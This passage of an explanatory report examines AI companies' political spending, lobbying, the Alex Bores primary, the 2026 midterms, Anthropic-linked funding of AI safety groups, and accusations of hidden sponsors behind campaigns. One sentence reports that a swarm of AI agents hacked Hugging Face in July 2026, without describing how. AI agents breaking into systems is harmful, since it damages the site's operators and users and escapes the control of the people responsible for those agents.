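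An executive's gift is weaker evidence than a company's. Brockman gains if OpenAI does well, and he surely knows what rules the company would like. But he is also a major donor to Donald Trump, so he may have political aims of his own. OpenAI itself isn't among Leading the Future's listed top donors. Treating Brockman's gift as OpenAI's would, for consistency, mean treating Amodei's as Anthropic's, though this makes little difference because Anthropic also gave to the network Amodei supported.

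Donations from investors are the weakest evidence about any single company. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has stakes in many AI businesses, and a single national standard could suit most of them. Larsen, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. He was treating Leading the Future as an arm of OpenAI, while the group treats his money as Anthropic's.

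Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC between April and June. The gifts from OpenAI's staff are poor evidence of the company's position, because its president is funding the other side.

### Lobbying

Lobbying is easier to attribute, because a company that lobbies the federal government pays for it directly and must report the cost every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). That was 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier.

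Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of the year, while OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Stan (2026) found in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter.

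These totals don't show which rules a company supported, because the disclosure forms name the subjects and bills that lobbyists worked on but don't require the company to give its position. Meta and Google also lobby on many issues besides AI. The companies have far more to spend than most of the groups that want to restrain them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong if Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action count.

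### The Alex Bores primary

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district Jerry Nadler was leaving. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary on June 23, 2026 effectively chose the next representative. Bores had led work on the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone create a new virus. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law.

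By mid-February, the super PAC had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had just spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future eventually spent $8.2 million against him. Sataua put Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million for the two networks together, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. On either count, Public First spent far more on the race than Leading the Future did.

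Each side accused the other of working for a company. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't.

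People connected to Anthropic were paying to help Bores, as Vlasto said. But Bores wrote his bill before they spent anything on his campaign, so their money can't be why he wanted it. They probably backed him because he already agreed with them.

Many of the ads against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, whose software the government uses for immigration enforcement, rather than his position on AI rules. Bores had left the company during Trump's first term and said this work was the reason. The attack was odd coming from a group backed by a Palantir co-founder, but it made sense in a district with many Democrats who dislike Trump's immigration policies.

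Leading the Future did something similar in a Texas primary, where American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI, so a voter could have seen it without learning that its funders cared about AI regulation. Gober won the nomination.

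Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, even though his side spent more, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's money beat him. Outside groups put more than $40 million into the race, and nobody knows how it would have gone without their spending. Voters may have disliked Palantir or the idea of Bores as Anthropic's candidate, or they may just have liked Lasher.

The result wasn't much of a defeat for AI regulation either. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate, according to a comment in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The commenter took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the result, but a simpler explanation is that it had little to celebrate.

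The spending might also have worked by frightening other politicians. White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly sending a message to other candidates. This is plausible but hard to test, because legislators who drop a bill for fear of a super PAC rarely say so. At least one politician was willing to criticize AI super PACs openly. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, did so in his campaign for the state senate and won.

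### The November elections

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites *WIRED* reporting that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. A group that backs candidates who were going to win anyway can claim a high success rate, so the overall number of winners is very weak evidence of influence.

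The network spent about $5 million, its largest sum on a competitive seat, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The AI industry's support may have hurt Graham, but Republicans also did badly elsewhere. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress.

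In fact, the candidates' party predicted these results better than which AI network supported them:

- In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer. Moskowitz won.
- In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat, Manny Rutinel.
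- In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary. The Democrat, Shomari Figures, kept the seat.
- In Nebraska, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican with about $270,000 in support from Public First, won. Cryptocurrency groups had spent $13.5 million against his opponent, so Public First can't take much credit.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million into the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on one Senate race in Ohio, so some of the headlines about the industry's election losses overstate AI's part in them.

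Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections.

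## Are AI safety groups funded by people who profit from Anthropic?

Some are. Two of the largest private funders of AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give more than either man. But Moskovitz has since given up his shares, and both men were funding this work years before Anthropic existed. Several of the groups they supported want Anthropic to stop what it is doing.

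AI safety groups study or warn about the danger that AI will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. They include Redwood Research, which does technical research; METR, which tests AI companies' models; and campaigners such as PauseAI. Most of their money comes from charitable grants, which are separate from the $40 million Anthropic gave to the political group Public First Action.

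### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away his fortune through a foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff, so the couple work with Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization they co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

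Besides its AI work, Coefficient Giving is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to chief executive Alexander Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The couple behind Good Ventures therefore still provided most of the money. One of the larger AI grants that year was $36 million for Redwood, as Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

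Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and became a non-voting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit. Their spokesman said they did this so they would not personally profit from selling the stock, but declined to name the nonprofit. These details come from a *New York Times* article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

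If the spokesman is right, the charge that Moskovitz funds AI warnings to enrich himself is wrong, but he could still have a motive to increase the nonprofit's wealth. If the nonprofit still holds $5 billion in Anthropic shares and a new law raises the company's value by 2 percent, it will have another $100 million to give away, almost three times as much as Redwood's grant. A donor who cares about the nonprofit's causes might want that money as much as another donor would want personal wealth. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders can't check whether it has kept the shares or whether it funds AI safety groups.

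Moskovitz's public comments are unlikely to have helped Anthropic's share price. As the company went public in November 2026, he said that it and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

### Family ties and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-known link between Coefficient and Anthropic is the marriage of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and, according to a history on the EA Forum, oversaw its AI safety grants. He now works at Anthropic.

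Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists several other ties, and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was formerly married to Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Askell, Clark and Dario Amodei have publicly pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity through an organization MacAskill co-founded. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

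Anthropic's leaders play down their ties to effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei as saying of the effective altruist label, "I don't identify with that terminology." She may well mean it, but the family and social connections exist whether or not anyone accepts the label.

The connections also predate Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed then that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Anyone judging Open Philanthropy by these ties in 2017 would have concluded that it was serving OpenAI. The same ties now seem to suggest that it serves Anthropic, the competitor the Amodeis left OpenAI to start.

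Open Philanthropy made a grant of about $1.2 million for AI safety research in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. Berger told Smith that the subject seemed "a lot weirder" back then. This timing counts against the idea that people set up AI safety philanthropy to help Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether the funders' choices changed once they had a stake in one of the companies.

Berger also told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Smith described Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, and expected it to be one of the two main channels for money from AI companies' share sales. An organization that hopes to advise rich donors has a reason not to offend them, even if it owns none of their company's stock.

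### Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and FTX

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led the 2021 funding round that Moskovitz joined. By then he had supported research on the dangers of AI for about a decade, and he still gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An American company that goes public has to name its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of its shares. A 1 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $15 billion, so an early investor could own billions of dollars of its stock without being named.

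In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. Its other donors include Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Musk's xAI competes with Anthropic, so a critic could use these ties to accuse FLI of serving either company.

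FLI's demands would be bad for both. In March 2023, about a week after Anthropic launched Claude, FLI published an open letter asking every developer to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In 2025 it organized a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. FLI has sometimes treated Anthropic more favorably than its competitors. A panel it convened in 2025 gave Anthropic the best overall safety grade of any company, but that grade was only a C+, and no company did better than a D on planning for catastrophe.

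The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early funder of AI safety groups, had a much larger stake in Anthropic. Under Sam Bankman-Fried, it invested $500 million in the company, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, made grants to the groups in 2022. FTX collapsed that November. Its bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers, so that stake no longer gives any AI safety donor a reason to favor Anthropic.

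### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion. By November they were worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

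Most of this money has not yet reached anyone. Pollard reported that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some could sell earlier, in February 2026, when the company arranged for investors to buy up to $6 billion in shares from current and former staff. Still, it is mostly premature to say that the founders' fortunes built the AI safety movement.

A nonprofit that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even before any money arrives. But the donors may give most of the money to other causes, such as malaria prevention or animal welfare.

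Groups that assess Anthropic have the most serious conflict of interest. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations in order to stay impartial. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large developers. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published no policy on gifts from the developers' employees.

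In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the kind of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that depended on those donations could own no Anthropic shares and still lose income if the share price fell. A ban on owning stock is therefore not enough, and METR's policy on donations deals with more of the problem.

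### Coxon's resignation and the charge against "Anthropic allies"

The funding became a national political issue in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on X that about 100 million people saw within two days, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Many lawmakers then called for regulation.

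Coxon was unlikely to be acting for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also told Axios that he had left two months before his stock options would have vested, Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Critics of the safety movement still argued that the alarm served the company.

On September 15, the conservative commentator David Strom accused AI companies of funding the push for their own regulation (*The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, 2026). The best-known version of the charge appeared two days later in the *Washington Examiner*, where Crozier wrote that allies of Anthropic were backing organizations that warn of AI's possible harms (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). On September 21, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The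 Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR as Anthropic's "favored" outside evaluator.

Curi and Caputo reported that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the Amodei and Karnofsky connections "the Anthropic knot". Sacks had made a similar accusation in late 2025, when he complained of "propaganda money" behind public hostility to AI. Fortune (2025) traced most of the money he meant to effective altruists.

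Crozier's charge is partly right. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. "Independent" overstates the autonomy of a group that gets most of its budget from one donor. But "allies" could mean a shareholder, an executive's husband or someone who merely agrees with Anthropic about the danger of AI, so it is hard to say what evidence would disprove the charge. Of these, only a shareholder would directly profit if Anthropic's competitors had to slow down.

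In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach. A group funded by a former Anthropic shareholder was therefore investigating Anthropic's chief competitor, but at that competitor's request. OpenAI presumably knew who Redwood's donors were and still trusted its work.

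### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston replied to the charge on September 25, in Model Republic's article on the backlash against AI safety. He was a party to the dispute, since he founded The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. He wanted to find out who was attacking the people who warn about AI, and whether the attacks were spontaneous.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and saying that existing liability law could replace regulation. He counted how often the accounts used each argument each day. All of the arguments had appeared before Coxon resigned, but each became much more common immediately afterward.

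According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts connected to the AI industry, the White House and their political operatives. He named Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, Alliance for the Future and the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. He also named Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* says that Sacks gave this deregulation group his blessing and that it planned to back Republicans in the midterms.

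Johnston makes a good case that industry-linked groups amplified the attacks, but he has much less evidence that anyone coordinated them. Coxon's resignation was major news, and Amodei published an essay around the same time calling for slower AI development. People who oppose regulation would have posted more that week even without coordinating. Johnston himself suggests that Amodei's essay explains some of the attention to METR.

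Another problem is that Johnston searched for people who were making the attacks. This is a reasonable way to see who took part, but a poor way to measure how much of the public criticism came from the industry. If 50 busy accounts with industry ties and 5,000 quiet ones without them all criticized effective altruism, a search for the most active promoters would mostly find the 50. Even so, Johnston found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who think fears about AI are industry hype.

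Matching language would have been better evidence of coordination than a rise in the number of posts on a subject, which has many more innocent explanations. An earlier investigation, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill on chip exports.

Commercial rivalry could also explain Innovation Council Action's part in the backlash. Musk, the owner of xAI, reportedly funds the group, which was attacking people whom critics associate with Anthropic. But in the same month, Musk joined Amodei and Altman in endorsing efforts to pace AI development. A wish to hurt Anthropic can't by itself explain both his reported donation and his public position.

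Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That may be true, but it doesn't clear the targets. If Moskovitz's money had corrupted AI safety research, the research would be corrupt whether or not the venture capitalists criticizing it were running a campaign of their own.

### Grantees who want Anthropic stopped

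The best evidence against a simple rivalry story is that some of the grantees have criticized Anthropic itself. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025, except that many of the signatories think the danger from AI is real.

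*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed the statement. Open Philanthropy had given the center about $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023, while its funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, still owned their Anthropic shares. Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, both signed. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14 million between 2016 and 2020, and Soares has argued for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The grants do not appear to have won Anthropic the recipients' support.

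Those grants are several years old, so they don't show that Coefficient would pay for such criticism now. The statement could also be accused of serving a rival. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business benefits from open-weight models, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes rapid AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no shares. These connections are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they are no better proof of the motives behind it than Karnofsky's marriage is of Redwood's motives.

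A skeptic could reply that a halt might benefit Anthropic, which has some of the best models. If every developer had to stop training more powerful models, the current leaders would keep their lead, continue to sell their existing models and save the cost of building the next generation. Amodei has also endorsed a slower pace. This objection has some merit for short or partial pauses, so a call to slow down doesn't by itself prove that a group is independent of the company.

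The argument is much less persuasive about the long halt that Soares wants. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to grow enormously, and it would be worth far less if it could never release a better model. Cheaper competitors, including developers of open-weight models, could also catch up with Anthropic's existing products.

### How donors can shape an agenda without giving orders

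Funding can influence what AI safety groups as a whole demand, even if everyone involved is honest and no donor has ever asked a grantee to help Anthropic. Suppose a foundation gets ten applications, six from groups that want companies to test their models and four from groups that want the companies shut down. Its staff sincerely think a shutdown is unrealistic, so they fund the six. Five years later, those six have researchers, lawyers and contacts in Congress, while most of the other four have closed. Legislators who ask what AI safety experts want will hear about testing, which Anthropic can accept.

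Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reported. A rejected applicant is not the most reliable judge of a funder's reasons, and Coefficient could have had ordinary doubts about PauseAI's tactics. But those doubts might come partly from years of friendship with people who build AI and think it can be done safely. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help companies reduce risks without slowing them down. He may be right about what is achievable, but this view also suits his interests as an Anthropic employee.

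In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects the new wealth to worsen the problem in Washington. He argues that only a few advocacy groups are ready for large political donations, and that each gift makes them better known and better connected, which helps them attract the next. His example is a draft federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have adopted some of the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI while overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht liked the bill, so he is not neutral about its critics. But his complaint is that the groups have committed themselves to one strategy and left politicians with few alternatives, not that they take orders from Anthropic.

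He also found that the prospective donors' opinions vary widely. Some want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, others want to release them gradually in public view, and a few would have the government take over the developers. Their money could support this range of views if they gave separately, but it probably won't if they all rely on the same few advisers. Coefficient has acknowledged the danger, and in October 2025 it asked other funders to enter the field and "correct our blind spots".

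AI safety groups may struggle to find donors with no stake in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of funding to Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales. That argument relies on a forecast of about $40 billion a year in gifts to all causes, and AI safety groups would get only part of it. The other large new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. A safety group that took the foundation's money instead of money from Anthropic's staff would still depend on the value of an AI company.

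## When has a hidden sponsor been found behind a campaign?

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's founders support AI safety groups fairly openly. A more serious accusation is that a campaign is a front group, a seemingly independent organization that an undisclosed sponsor set up or controls. This accusation, or a similar one, has come up in at least six AI disputes since 2025. Four concerned critics of AI companies or their data centers, and two concerned campaigns friendly to the industry.

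An accuser needs a record of payment, an admission or good testimony from people involved to show that a campaign has a hidden sponsor. The campaign needs evidence that rules the sponsor out to disprove the charge, such as complete accounts, which few campaigns publish. Many accusations therefore remain neither proven nor disproven.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

Each side in an American lawsuit can gather evidence by sending outsiders a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave the company this power, which most accusers lack, and in 2025 it subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology,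 and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics, perhaps with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid for the company. It had some reason to ask about Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

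But OpenAI's requests went well beyond that question. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, transcribes all nine of the requests it made to Encode. One was for records of any donation from Musk, which would have done much to test the suspicion. Others were for the name of every donor, with dates and amounts, and for all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, the California bill on AI transparency.

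Kwon replied that lawyers normally start with broad wording and negotiate it down. That is true, but a tiny nonprofit needs a lawyer to negotiate. At the time, Encode was lobbying for SB 53, while OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed certain federal or international safety agreements. OpenAI could have learned from Encode's messages how its opponents were lobbying and whom they had spoken to.

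The subpoenas burdened even groups that handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, saving it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only employee, held records of confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. He told Field that every insurer he approached after the subpoenas refused to cover the group, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

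Little evidence linked Encode to Musk. Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to an article on MEXC. Musk's donation to the institute was a decade old and could be found without a subpoena.

Kwon also found it suspicious that The Midas Project was so new. Johnston replied, in a post that Futurism quoted, that it was 19 months old. It was therefore founded in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, so the timing gave Kwon a reason for suspicion. But the lawsuit was big news, and could have drawn people's attention to OpenAI's structure without Musk paying them. The Midas Project had also brought in less than $75,000 in the previous year, and Johnston had said that Musk ran xAI badly enough to make OpenAI "saintly in comparison".

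Encode and Johnston denied taking money from Musk or ever speaking with him. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with him. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said it got no reply.

In August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and any part Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The court had become wary of how much OpenAI was asking for. In October, Kwon said that discovery was closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, believed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but wrote of the subpoenas, "this doesn't seem great" (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

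In April 2026, OpenAI took its complaint about Musk to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The accusation that Musk or Meta paid any of the seven groups to oppose OpenAI remains unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have confirmed it by late 2026.

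### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI had better grounds for suspicion about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) because outsiders knew little about it. CANI supported a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. In the spring of 2025, an OpenAI lawyer suggested in a letter that the group's arguments echoed Musk's, according to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025).

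In July OpenAI complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's campaign and lobbying rules. It accused CANI of breaking lobbying law and having hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*. ChainCatcher reported that OpenAI alleged CANI might have fabricated its leaders' identities and had failed to report what it spent lobbying for the bill.

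These allegations are serious, but most of them have nothing to do with Musk. A group could fail to report its spending because it wants to protect a donor's privacy or because its staff misunderstood the rules. Even if the commission agreed with OpenAI about the missing reports, it would still have to find out where the money came from.

OpenAI's most specific clue about Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, was that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. But the company's owners, an elderly couple, said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

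CANI denied any link to Musk. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, complained that groups like CANI continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". The complaint was reasonable in CANI's case, because a denial that doesn't name the real donors is hard to check.

CANI was also reportedly behind a ballot measure that Poornima Ramarao filed in December 2025. According to Ballotpedia, it would have let a state board reverse nonprofits' conversions into businesses, including those since the start of 2024. Ramarao, the mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, said the measure was a response to OpenAI's restructuring. She had reason to oppose the company without any encouragement from Musk, but that doesn't explain who was paying for CANI's work.

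As of late 2026, the commission does not appear to have announced a ruling on the complaint. Musk has not been shown to have sponsored CANI, and its funders remain unknown.

### Alexander Oldham's ballot measures

On the day Ramarao filed her measure, a Californian named Alexander Oldham filed two of his own. They would have created state bodies to check that AI companies kept their commitments, such as releasing advanced models securely and continuing to employ people. Oldham had worked for his family's boat-chartering business and had no experience with political campaigns, so people in the field wondered who was behind him.

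OpenAI looked into Oldham and found two connections to its adversaries. His stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and his mother was a friend of Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. She had also invested with Ravine. OpenAI asked the Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate, and also raised a possible link to CANI.

Oldham said all of this was coincidence. In an interview with Politico that SFist summarized, he said he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather's death 20 years earlier. He said he had met Ravine a few times about a decade ago, had never heard of CANI, and had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them.

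Oldham's account is fairly believable, because a company trying to hide its involvement would be foolish to choose the stepbrother of one of its own senior employees. One of the measures also concerned public benefit corporations that develop AI, such as Anthropic.

The lack of a real campaign also counts in his favor. Each measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*. Collecting that many usually costs millions of dollars. Oldham said he never planned a serious campaign and only wanted to draw attention to the subject. A wealthy sponsor who wanted the measures to become law would have paid people to collect signatures, though one who only wanted to annoy OpenAI might not have.

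The state cleared both measures for signature gathering on February 4, 2026, and Oldham withdrew them later that month. The notices to county clerks, *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* (Hackeling, 2026) and *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026), give no reason, but Oldham blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". His withdrawal isn't an admission, because a person with no lawyers or staff might well give up when a company that large files a complaint about him.

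There is no known ruling on that complaint either. The family connections are real, but nobody has produced evidence of a payment or an instruction from Anthropic or Ravine, so their sponsorship is unproven.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI itself was the sponsor in a dispute over children's use of chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's media, promoted competing California ballot measures on the subject. In January 2026 they dropped these and announced a joint measure, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. It would require AI companies to verify users' ages and add safeguards for those under 18, and OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to promote it.

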